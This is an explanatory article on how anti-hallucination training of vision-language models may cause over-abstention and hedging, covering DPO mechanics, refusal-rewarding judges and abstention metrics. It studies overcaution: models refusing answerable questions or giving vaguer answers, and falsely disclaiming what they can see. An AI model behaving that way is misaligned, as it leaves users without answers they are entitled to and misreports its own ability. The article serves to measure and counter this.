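# Over-abstention and hedging in vision-language models after training against hallucination

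## What over-abstention and hedging are

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Their best-known fault is hallucination, which means stating something the image does not support, and developers train models specifically to reduce it. Over-abstention is a possible side effect of that training, in which the model declines to answer a question that it could have answered from the image. Hedging is a milder effect, in which the model answers but weakens its claim with words such as "possibly" or "might be".

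### Five responses to one question

Take a photograph of a kitchen. On the counter there is a kettle and a chopping board with a knife on it, and a round clock on the wall above shows ten past four. Someone asks what time the clock shows. A model might respond in any of these ways:

- "Ten past four."
- "Half past nine."
- "I can't determine the time from this image."
- "It might be ten past four."
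- "There is a round clock on the wall above the counter."

The first response is correct and the second is a hallucination. The third is an abstention, which withholds an answer either by refusing outright or by saying that the image does not give enough information. The fourth is a hedge, which weakens a claim without withdrawing it. Another hedge would be "ten past four or ten past five." The last response is true but does not help the person who asked. It contains no false statement and no refusal, so it would pass a check for either.

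Some responses combine two of these. A mixed response contains both refusal language and an attempted answer, as in "I can't tell the time from this image, but it looks like ten past four."

Researchers distinguish abstentions from hedges in different ways. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in text-only language models, treat abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and classify mixed responses as "partial abstention". Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, count a hedged answer as an attempted answer and record mixed responses with a separate flag. So if training made a model say "it might be ten past four" where it used to say "ten past four", its abstention would rise under the survey's definition but not under the second paper's. Counting hedges separately from abstentions avoids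 this discrepancy and reflects what the user gets, since the hedged answer still gives the time.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, the abstention about the clock is better than "half past nine" and worse than "it might be ten past four". The ranking doesn't specify how much better each response is than the next, though, and much of the argument over caution is about those differences.

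The same document includes a case where abstaining is correct because the photograph is unclear. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of a response that says the label is hard to make out and asks for the name of the medication. It marks as violations both a bare "I can't answer that" and a claim that the pill looks like ibuprofen.

### Answerable questions, and two meanings of "could have answered"

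A question is answerable if a person can establish its answer from the image, using ordinary knowledge where needed, such as how to read a clock. This follows *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026), which defines answerability by whether the image provides sufficient evidence. A question is unanswerable if the image does not settle it. The evidence may be missing, as when someone asks who bought the kettle. It may be ambiguous, as when the clock face alone leaves open whether it is afternoon or the middle of the night. Or the image may contradict the question's premise, as when someone asks the colour of a toaster that is not there.

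Sorting real questions this way is harder than in the kitchen example. He and Chen built a test set from ordinary photographs, using one model to write questions and a second to check the supposedly unanswerable ones against the images. Of 4,066 candidates, 926 passed. Their earlier filtering probably explains some of that loss, since it kept questions whose labels were hard for a text-only classifier to predict, and mislabelled questions would tend to be among those. Still, a refusal may look needless only because the question was mislabelled.

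Even with perfect labels, "the model could have answered" can mean either that the image settles the question or that this particular model would have answered correctly. In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) distinguish an extrinsic boundary, which separates what is present in the image from what is absent, from an intrinsic boundary, which encloses what a given model can perceive in the image or supply from the knowledge stored in its parameters. A question can fall inside the extrinsic boundary but outside the intrinsic one, and Wang and colleagues want the model to refuse in that case too.

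To locate the intrinsic boundary, they ask the original model each question several times and use the share of correct responses as its confidence, so whether the model would have got a question right is expressed as a probability.

Suppose a model abstains when asked to read a clock like the one in the kitchen, and it reads such clocks correctly three times in ten. The refusal is excessive judged by the image, because the clock is in plain view, but it seems prudent given the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues score a correct response +1, a refusal 0 and an incorrect response −1, so this model would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 by answering, compared with 0 by refusing. Answering and refusing score the same on average when the model has an even chance of being right. A model that reads such clocks correctly nine times in ten loses an expected 0.8 points each time it refuses.

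In the strict sense, a model over-abstains when it declines to answer a question that can be answered from the image and that it would otherwise have answered correctly. The false abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, whether or not it would have answered them correctly. It therefore includes abstentions that spared the user a wrong answer.

If over-abstention is judged against the model's own ability, a model that cannot read clocks and refuses every question about them never over-abstains. This complicates studying the effect of training, because training can damage an ability as well as change the model's willingness to use it. If a model read clocks well before training and badly afterwards, its new refusals seem prudent given its present ability but excessive given its former ability. The fair comparison for a claim about training is with the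 same model before training, on the same questions.

### How developers train against hallucination

Training against hallucination usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions about images. In one method, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each input (an image and a question) with a response they want, then adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The data contains no examples of wrong responses marked as wrong.

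In preference optimisation, each training item has two responses to the same input, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In training against hallucination, the rejected response might include something the image doesn't support, such as "half past nine" as the time or a toaster in the kitchen.

The older way of learning from such pairs was to train a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then to improve the language model against that reward by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, is the most used form of preference optimisation. It computes a loss for each pair, and training minimises the average of that loss over all the pairs:

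$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the input, which for a vision-language model is the image and the text. $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. The comparison with the reference model replaces an explicit penalty for drifting away from it (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

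The quantity $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which training has so far raised or lowered the log-probability of response $y$. Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both responses and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. An update then raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that this push is large for pairs where training has so far raised the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one, and that it fades once the model has moved well towards the preferred response.

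That describes how a single pair pushes the probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee where they end up, because the loss depends only on the difference between $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response has risen by 5 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 15. The difference is 20, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is about 0.13. If the two log-probabilities have instead fallen by 5 and 25, the difference and the loss are the same, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to produce the preferred response.

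*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) examines this effect under the name "likelihood displacement" and traces it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. The probability that both responses lose has to go to some other response, which can defeat the purpose of the training. In one experiment, DPO training meant to make a text model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The trained model's refusal rate therefore has to be measured, because the preferred and rejected responses alone are not enough to predict it.

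### Refusals with a different cause

A model with heavy safety training might refuse to read the clock in a kitchen photograph because the photograph also shows a knife and the model classifies the request as dangerous. To the user, this looks much the same as a refusal caused by uncertainty about the time.

Wen and colleagues list three grounds on which a model may abstain: the question can't be answered from the material at hand, the model lacks confidence in its answer, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. The first two correspond roughly to the standard of the image and the standard of the model. The third has separate causes in training, so a test that lumps all refusals together could lead researchers to attribute refusals caused by safety training to hallucination training.

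Suresh and colleagues sort refusals by the reason given. An evidence-based refusal cites something missing from the image or an error in the question. A safety-based refusal describes the request as harmful or disallowed, and a generic refusal gives no clear reason of either kind. They asked three openly available models 900 harmless but unanswerable questions and used another language model to label the responses. With no added instructions, no response was a safety-based refusal. When they added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, safety-based refusals still never exceeded 2.4% of responses.

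On harmless questions, then, safety refusals seem to make up only a small share of refusals, at least for those three models. Generic refusals are a bigger problem. Without added instructions, they made up 29% to 38% of all refusals, depending on the model, and nobody can tell from the text what caused them. A stated reason is better evidence but not proof, because a model that has learned a stock sentence about insufficient visual information can produce it without detecting that anything is missing. Suresh and colleagues also warn against treating a high refusal rate as a sign that a model recognises missing evidence.

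### The question, and two kinds of training

Training against hallucination may make vision-language models withhold answers, or give vaguer ones, when the image supports the answer and the model would otherwise have got it right. Whether it does depends on the kind of training, because "training against hallucination" covers two rather different practices.

Some developers deliberately include refusals among the preferred responses. In supervised training, Wang and colleagues use the correct answer for questions that the original model usually gets right, and a templated refusal for questions that it usually gets wrong or that the image cannot settle. Their preference pairs favour a correct answer over a refusal when the model knows the answer, and a refusal over an incorrect answer when it does not. This training is meant to increase refusals, but the model may also start refusing questions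 it could have answered. Research on text-only models gives some grounds for this worry. Wen and colleagues report that supervised training on examples of abstention improves abstention but can also cause over-abstention, and that preference optimisation can relieve or worsen the problem depending on what the pairs favour.

The other practice only penalises unsupported statements. The preferred response describes the kitchen correctly, the rejected one adds a toaster that isn't there, and the data contains no refusals. If a model trained this way began to decline questions about the clock, it would not be copying any training example. There are reasons to think such pairs could still favour caution, but experiments with refusal templates cannot show whether they do.

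## Why training against hallucination might make a model withhold answers

A model that is unsure of an answer can either risk an error or withhold the answer, and the better choice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Training against hallucination increases that penalty, which is one reason to expect the model to withhold some answers. The way developers build their training pairs gives other reasons.

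### The cost of an error

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and an error −c. A model with probability p of being right can expect this many points from answering:

$$p - c(1-p) = (1+c)\,p - c$$

Abstaining always scores zero, so answering pays only when p is greater than c/(1+c).

The threshold is 0.5 with c = 1, the penalty that Wang and colleagues use, and 0.8 with c = 4. If a model reads clocks correctly 70% of the time, answering earns it an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per question at c = 1. At c = 4, answering earns it an average of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 points, so it should abstain.

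Over a hundred such questions, the model would withhold 70 correct answers to avoid 30 wrong ones. Those 70 are over-abstentions in the strict sense, even though the model's estimate of its own accuracy is exactly right and the scoring rule rewards abstaining. To avoid them, the model would have to predict which of the hundred clocks it would misread.

Accuracy-only grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, corresponds to c = 0, so the threshold for answering is zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They found that nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". Such grading works against over-abstention, because a developer who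 trains against hallucination but picks the final model by accuracy has a reason to discard versions that refuse a lot.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the same work, measured how a simple precaution against errors affects accuracy. They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the precaution cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score at c = 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. The share of wrong answers must therefore have fallen from about 28% to 9%. Per hundred questions, the model gave up about ten correct answers to avoid nineteen errors, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a correct answer. By the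 same calculation, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost seven correct answers and avoided thirty errors.

Kalai and colleagues also tried stating the penalty in the question. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so refusing every question would have scored higher. The experiment shows that even a sensible precaution discards some correct answers, but it can't show that training makes a model over-abstain, because the questions were text-only and the precaution involved no retraining.

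If a model withholds answers because it weighs risk in this way, it should refuse mostly the questions on which its confidence is lowest. A model that reads a clock correctly 95% of the time should still give the time when c = 4.

### Judges that only look for hallucinations

Training against hallucination can have the opposite fault from accuracy-only grading. If a judge only checks whether a response contains a false claim, a correct answer and a refusal get the same mark. Only answering risks a bad mark, so refusing is safer unless the model is certain. The confidence needed to justify answering has moved from 0 to 1, the limit of c/(1+c) as the penalty c grows. Kalai and colleagues point out the extreme case of a model that always outputs "I don't know" and so makes no errors.

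A real training pipeline came close to this. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, trained a classifier to detect hallucinations and used it to build preference pairs. To label the classifier's training data, they gave DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, written instructions with worked examples. One example asks where a photograph was taken. The human answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The evaluated response says the photograph shows an airport but the specific location "cannot be determined from the image". The instructions classify this response as free of hallucination and add that a model may express uncertainty or fail to answer directly.

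The slogan answers the question, so the response abstains on an answerable question, and it is labeled as not hallucinated. The instructions ask for a rating from 0 to 6 that also reflects how informative the response is. An uninformative response without hallucination gets 3, a very informative one without hallucination gets 5 or 6, and a very informative one with hallucination gets only 2. But the classifier that picks the training pairs sorts responses only into hallucinated and not hallucinated, so it treats a response rated 3 the same as one rated 6.

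For each prompt, Yu and colleagues sample five responses from the model in training. The preferred response is the one the classifier rates least likely to contain a hallucination, and the rejected response is the one it rates most likely to. If the model produces a refusal, this rule can make it the preferred response, so a dataset could teach some refusal even if nobody designed it to. Researchers would need to check the preferred responses for refusals before describing training data as "answer-only".

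### A refusal that fits every image

A model can easily learn to refuse too broadly, because "I can't determine this from the image" fits any photograph and almost any question, while a specific answer such as "ten past four" is right for only a few photographs.

Suppose developers train a model on preference pairs for unanswerable questions. In every pair, the preferred response is the same refusal template and the rejected response is an invented answer. The model can lower its training loss on these pairs by learning to recognise when the evidence is missing, or by becoming more likely to produce the template whatever the image shows.

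A toy calculation shows how DPO can teach a model to produce the template on every input. Suppose the model's tendency to produce the template is b + v(x), where b is the same for every input and v(x) depends on the particular image and question. At the start of training, every pair has equal weight. All 1,000 pairs increase b, but each v(x) is increased only by its own pair and by pairs with similar images and questions. DPO computes its loss only on the training inputs, so if those include no answerable questions, the loss doesn't reflect that the template has become more likely on answerable questions too.

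The remedy is to add pairs on answerable questions in which the template is the rejected response. With 1,000 such pairs, the initial pushes on b cancel out, and the model can improve only by distinguishing the two kinds of question. With 200, b still gets a net upward push of 800. A real model has no single number b, and the pushes fade as training proceeds, so the calculation indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

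This argument is an inference from how the training works, and its predictions differ from those of the scoring rule. If refusal spreads this way, it could appear on questions that the model used to answer confidently and correctly, and it should depend heavily on the mix of pairs. Wang and colleagues test this directly by comparing different pair types.

False refusals are also hard to detect. If a model can read the clock in a photograph, "I can't determine the time" is untrue, but checking the response against the photograph will not reveal that. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) gives a text example in which a model knows that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement. Asked about the outcome, the model replies that it isn't certain about any aspect of the negotiations. Karpowicz considers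 this reply untruthful because it disclaims knowledge the model has.

### Good descriptions paired with altered images

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make an argument about training data that contains no refusals. The argument concerns a family of methods that pair one description with two images. These methods train the model to prefer the description paired with the original image over the same description paired with a damaged or unrelated one. The aim is to make the model rely on the image rather than on what usually appears in such scenes. Yang and colleagues trace the approach to mDPO, a method from 2024.

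In the notation of the DPO loss, with $y$ for the description, $v^+$ for the original image and $v^-$ for the altered one, the loss for one item is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y \mid v^+) - \Delta(y \mid v^-)]\big)$$

Training therefore lowers the probability of the whole description on the altered image, including any parts that are still true of it.

If the clock is masked out of a photograph, the sentence "A kettle and a chopping board stand on the counter below a round clock" is still right about the kettle and the chopping board. The log-probability of the sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, and the loss depends only on that sum. If training lowers the sum by 3, the clock phrase might account for the whole drop, which is what the developers want. But the loss would be the same if the kettle, the chopping board and the clock each accounted for 1, and the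 model would then be about 2.7 times less likely to mention a kettle that is in plain view.

Yang and colleagues infer that a model trained this way becomes conservative. They expect it to write shorter, less detailed descriptions and to interpret ambiguous parts of an image less readily. They also expect it to lose some of the general knowledge from its earlier training.

A counterargument they don't consider is that the same sentence also appears with the original photograph, where training raises its probability. The kettle looks nearly the same in both photographs, so the upward and downward pushes on the words about the kettle should largely cancel. Most of the remaining effect would be on the words about the clock, which is the only thing that differs. The amount of cancellation would depend on how the photograph was altered. Carefully masking the clock leaves the rest of the scene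 intact, whereas a random crop might cut the kettle in half.

Yang and colleagues added items that pair a description with an original and an altered image to the training data of an existing method, SENTINEL. They used the combined data to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available vision-language model from 2023. They measured hallucination and general ability, but didn't test directly for conservatism or measure length, level of detail or refusals. On photographs with an object masked out, the share of descriptions that mentioned the missing object fell from 38.8% with SENTINEL alone to 8.6% with the added items. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. A loss that small could come from withheld answers, vaguer answers or plain mistakes, and benchmark accuracy doesn't show which.

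The results for mDPO are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it cut the same model's accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 58.2% to 47.3%, again with no indication of how much of the drop is refusal. But in Yu and colleagues' results, the share of an image's objects that the model's descriptions mention rose slightly with mDPO, from 51.6% to 52.4%, while the share of descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 24.5%. If the training had made the model reluctant to describe what it sees, the share of objects mentioned should have fallen. So the best available check on the conservatism argument counts against it, at least for objects.

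HII-DPO, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, avoids the problem. They mask an object in a photograph, ask the model for ten descriptions and keep the photograph if at least five mention the missing object. They then build pairs in which both responses describe the same altered photograph and start with the same text. The preferred response continues with an accurate sentence and the rejected one with a sentence that contains a hallucination, so no true description is rejected merely because the image has changed.

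Their mathematical appendix suggests a different way in which even these pairs might cause omissions. It splits the odds that a model claims an object is present into two factors:

$$\text{odds of claiming the object} = \text{strength of the visual evidence} \times \text{prior odds in such a scene}$$

Training on masked photographs can improve the first factor, the visual evidence, but it can also shrink the second, the prior odds. For example, if a real clock is half hidden behind a cupboard door, the visual evidence might favour a clock by only 2 to 1. If the model's prior odds for a clock in a kitchen are 4 to 1, the combined odds are 8 to 1, and it mentions the clock 89% of the time. If training cuts the prior odds to 1 to 4, the combined odds fall to 1 to 2, and it mentions the clock only 33% of the time.

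Yang and colleagues accept that weakening these expectations can hurt when a model has to rely on common sense. On this account, the model should mostly omit things that are small, blurred or partly hidden. HII-DPO did little overall damage to LLaVA-1.5-7B on their general benchmarks. One score fell by 0.7 points, one stayed the same and two rose. But those benchmarks don't test hard-to-see objects separately, so the loss that the odds calculation predicts might not show up in the scores.

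### What the starting model already produces

All of these arguments face a limit, because preference optimisation works on the responses that a model already tends to give. Yu and colleagues put this in terms of the ideal solution that DPO aims for:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to input $x$, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the DPO loss. The trained model's probability of giving a response is the starting model's probability multiplied by a weight that grows with the reward. If the starting model almost never gives a response, even a large weight may leave the response rare.

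Suppose someone asks a model what time the kitchen clock shows, and a judge gives a reward of 1 to any response without a false statement and 0 to the rest. With β = 0.1, each response without a false statement gets about 22,000 times the weight of the wrong answer. The starting probabilities in this table are invented.

| Response | Before training | Reward | After ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|
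| "Ten past four." | 30% | 1 | 74.8% |
| "Half past nine." | 59.9% | 0 | under 0.01% |
| "There is a round clock on the wall above the counter." | 10% | 1 | 24.9% |
| "I can't determine the time from this image." | 0.1% | 1 | 0.25% |

The judge rewards the refusal as much as the correct answer, yet the refusal stays rare. Every response without a hallucination, including both of these, has become about two and a half times more likely, so there are still 300 correct answers for each refusal. In this idealised setting, a judge that only checks for hallucinations can't make a correct answer less likely than it was before training.

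The share of responses that mention the round clock but don't tell the user the time has also grown, to a quarter of the total. The share of hedges such as "it might be ten past four" would grow too if the judge accepted them.

The following prediction is an inference from this, not a finding of Yu and colleagues. If a model almost never refuses before training, pairs that contain only answers should be more likely to make it omit details or hedge than refuse openly. Most image descriptions already omit something and many contain a "possibly", so training has many such responses to amplify. Any new refusals should appear mainly on questions the model usually got wrong, because correct answers to those questions were also rare. Most of these refusals would therefore not be over-abstentions.

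The formula suggests that preferred responses within the model's existing range should have a larger effect, and some of the evidence fits. Yu and colleagues compared two training sets that differed only in the preferred responses. One used the model's own clean responses, and the other used reference answers from existing datasets, which the model would rarely have written. The model hallucinated on 34% of the questions in the MMHal-Bench benchmark after training on its own responses, compared with 48% after training on the reference answers. The results of their full method also show a slight sign of omission, as the share of objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned fell from 51.6% to 48.6%, while the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 13.6%.

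Whether a refusal is too rare for training to make it common depends on the strength of the training. Suppose a refusal starts with a probability of one in a million, earns a reward of 1 and competes only with wrong answers. At β = 0.1, its probability rises to about 2%. Halving β to 0.05 squares the weight, and the probability rises to over 99%. The DPO loss also keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so the loss itself doesn't cap the weight.

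The formula also treats each input separately, but real training changes parameters that all inputs share, so a refusal learned on one set of images could spread to others. Training can also raise the probability of responses that appear in none of the training pairs, as happened in the likelihood displacement experiments on text models. For both reasons, a real model's values could be higher or lower than those in the table.

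The prediction also assumes that the starting model rarely refuses, but some models refuse often. The three openly available models that Suresh and colleagues tested declined some unanswerable questions without being told to. If such a model also declines a fair number of answerable questions, training on answer-only pairs could increase its open refusals as well, particularly if the judge scores a refusal the same as a correct answer.

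## How caution is measured separately from accuracy

Accuracy scores count refusals and wrong answers the same way, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a model has started withholding answers or making more mistakes. To tell these apart, researchers need a test that records abstentions separately and includes both answerable and unanswerable questions.

### Outcomes and rates

A response to an answerable question can be correct, wrong or an abstention. Every answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so the response can only be wrong or an abstention. Suppose two models each receive 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. Model A never abstains and Model B abstains often.

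| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 80 | 62 |
| Answerable, wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Answerable, abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 100 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 0 | 90 |

The main rates come from dividing these counts.

| Rate | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False abstention rate | abstentions on answerable questions ÷ answerable questions | 0% | 30% |
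| Correct abstention rate | abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ unanswerable questions | 0% | 90% |
| Coverage of answerable questions | answers to answerable questions ÷ answerable questions | 100% | 70% |
| Answered accuracy, answerable questions | correct answers ÷ answers to answerable questions | 80% | 88.6% |
| Answered accuracy, all questions | correct answers ÷ all answers | 40% | 77.5% |

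How cautious a model appears depends on which questions are in the denominator. B answered only 40% of all 200 questions, but 90 of its 120 abstentions were right. Treating the unanswered 60% as needless refusals would give twice the true false abstention rate.

A common summary is the share of questions a model handles properly, by answering an answerable question correctly or abstaining on an unanswerable one. On the even mix B leads by 76% to 40%. If $s$ is the share of answerable questions, the two scores are

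$$A:\ 0.80\,s \qquad\qquad B:\ 0.62\,s + 0.90\,(1-s)$$

At $s = 0.95$, A leads by 76% to 63.4%, although neither model has changed. They tie when about 83% of the questions are answerable. Test designers choose the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, often for convenience. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for instance, presents a set of 2,079 questions, about half of them answerable. If nearly all of a user's questions are answerable, an even mix overstates how much B's caution helps that user. The false and correct abstention rates each use only one kind of question, so the mix doesn't affect them.

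Both rates are necessary, because a model can get a perfect correct abstention rate by refusing everything. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that the openly available model LLaVA recognised 96.7% of unanswerable questions but also labelled almost all the answerable ones unanswerable.

### Combined scores

Researchers often want a single number or curve for ranking models, and every way of combining the rates discards some information.

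Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, compare coverage, the share of questions a system answers, with risk, the error rate among those answers. Each system pairs a model that always produces an answer with a selection function that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct and withholds it if the estimate falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually risk, so varying it traces a curve of risk against coverage.

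*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports one such curve for 300 questions about videos. With no threshold, the system answered 296 questions and got 23.6% of them wrong. With a stricter threshold it answered 191 and got 9.4% wrong, and with a very strict one it answered 52 and got 1.9% wrong. Going from 296 answers to 191 avoided 52 errors but lost about 53 correct answers, or about one per error avoided. Going from 191 to 52 avoided 17 errors but lost about 122 correct answers, or about seven per error avoided. Risk fell at both steps. Coverage doesn't show the difference between them because it counts a withheld correct answer the same as a withheld error.

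Over-abstention is easy to count in these systems because they generate an answer before deciding whether to withhold it. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) counted it for BLIP2, an older vision-language model, on questions that need common sense or outside knowledge. With a threshold meant to keep errors at or below 10%, the system answered about 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of BLIP2's correct answers. Its actual error rate was 6.1%, so the threshold was stricter than the target required.

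When a model has learned to write refusals, there is no withheld answer to inspect, and its results give a single point instead of a risk-coverage curve. On the answerable questions, B has 70% coverage at 11.4% risk. If A had skipped 30 questions at random, it would have kept about 56 correct answers out of 70. B got 62 correct, so either its refusals probably fall mostly on harder questions or its answers are better than A's, but we can't tell which from this point alone.

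A threshold chosen to meet a risk target on one dataset may miss that target on another. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) gives this as a reason for using effective reliability, another measure from Whitehead and colleagues. Effective reliability is the average score per question when each error subtracts c points, the same scoring rule that underlies the confidence threshold c/(1+c). Whitehead and colleagues report it for c = 1, 10 and 100.

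On the answerable questions alone, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.54 when c, the penalty for an error, is 1. They tie at c = 1.5. At c = 10, A scores −1.20 and B scores −0.18, and a model that refused every question would beat both with a score of zero. The ranking depends on the penalty, and the test can't determine what the penalty should be.

Whitehead and colleagues also give partial credit, because ten people may describe the same thing in different words. An answer gets full credit if at least four of the ten annotators gave it, and about 0.3 if only one did. The penalty applies only to answers that match no annotator, so a guess that matches one still scores about 0.3, even at c = 100.

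The trust score that Wang and colleagues use is effective reliability at c = 1 without partial credit. The wrong responses are whatever remains after the correct ones and the refusals, so

$$\text{accuracy} - (1 - \text{accuracy} - \text{refusal rate}) = 2 \times \text{accuracy} + \text{refusal rate} - 1$$

Over all 200 questions, A has a trust score of −0.20 and B has a trust score of 0.22. A refusal scores zero whether or not the question can be answered from the image, so the score doesn't show which kind of question the model refused. If training replaced ten correct answers and ten wrong ones with refusals, the score would not change.

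Another approach is to test a model on pairs of questions. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark that matches each unanswerable question with an answerable version. Its main score, dual accuracy, counts a pair as a success only if the model answers the answerable version correctly and withholds an answer on the other. A model that always refuses scores zero, as does one that never refuses. If the 200 invented questions formed 100 pairs, A would score 0% and B between 52% and 62%, depending on how many pairs contained two failures.

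Dual accuracy counts a pair as failed whether the model wrongly abstained on the answerable version, answered it incorrectly or invented an answer to the unanswerable version. For example, in *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) added an instruction that encouraged a LLaVA model to abstain on the MM-UPD questions with mismatched images. Accuracy on the answerable versions fell from 76.3% to 63.0%, and accuracy on the unanswerable versions rose from 78.1% to 97.1%, but dual accuracy hardly changed, from 53.4% to 52.3%.

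A fall in accuracy on the answerable versions may also overstate the loss of knowledge. *CLIP-UP* (2025), which presents a method for teaching models to abstain, points out that a model can pick the right option by ruling out the others. Training that discourages this shortcut could lower accuracy on questions the model had answered only by elimination.

For questions that don't come in pairs, Hasanov and colleagues use the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and accuracy on unanswerable ones. On UNK-VQA, another benchmark with both kinds of question, their model scored 37.5% on answerable questions and 33.2% on unanswerable ones without the instruction, and 6.1% and 93.8% with it. The ordinary average would have risen from about 35% to 50%, but the harmonic mean fell from 35.2% to 11.5%. The harmonic mean drops when either accuracy collapses, but it doesn't distinguish refusals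 from wrong answers on answerable questions.

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, judge refusals by what the model knew before training. They ask the original model each question ten times and label the question known if at least 70% of the answers are correct. Their "truthful rate" is the share of questions that the trained model answers correctly plus the share that it refuses and that were labeled unknown.

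Because of the cut-off, a question the model used to get right six times in ten is labelled "unknown", so refusing it gets full credit, while answering it gets 0.6 on average. Under the trust score, answering would do better, with an expected 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points compared with zero for refusing. After supervised fine-tuning, the truthful rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 47.6% to 67.1%, even though the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 45.8% to 34.4%.

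### Which correct answers were lost

Suppose A and B are the same model before and after training. The totals show 18 fewer correct answers and 30 new abstentions on answerable questions, but they don't determine how many of the abstentions are over-abstentions. B might have abstained on all 20 questions that A got wrong and on 10 that A got right, and made 8 new mistakes, which would be 10 over-abstentions. Or B might have abstained on 30 questions that A got right and corrected 12 of A's errors, which would be 30 over-abstentions. Both cases produce B's column in the table.

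Researchers can settle this by labelling the same questions before and after. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, defines a loss rate L and a correction rate F, both as shares of all answerable questions:

$$L = \frac{\text{correct before, not correct after}}{\text{answerable questions}} \qquad F = \frac{\text{not correct before, correct after}}{\text{answerable questions}}$$

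The change in accuracy is corrections minus losses (F − L), so the two can cancel. Zhang applied a version of CLIP-UP to a model that had already learned the task and tested it on 5,626 answerable questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points, the net result of 62 lost correct answers and 41 corrections.

The 62 lost answers also included a disproportionate number that the model had recently learned. The earlier task training had corrected the model's answers to 57 questions, and the model lost 17 of those correct answers when abstention was added.

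L alone doesn't measure over-abstention, because it can also include correct answers that became wrong answers. Over-abstention can be measured by counting only the losses that became abstentions. Zhang's own method doesn't need this separate count, because it leaves the answering model unchanged and can only replace an answer with "none of the above". Every correct answer it loses is therefore an over-abstention.

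Similar overall refusal rates can also hide changes on individual questions. Suresh and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an instruction about harmful requests, placed either before or after each of their unanswerable questions. The refusal rates for the two positions differed by 0.8 percentage points, but about one question in seven got an answer with one position and a refusal with the other.

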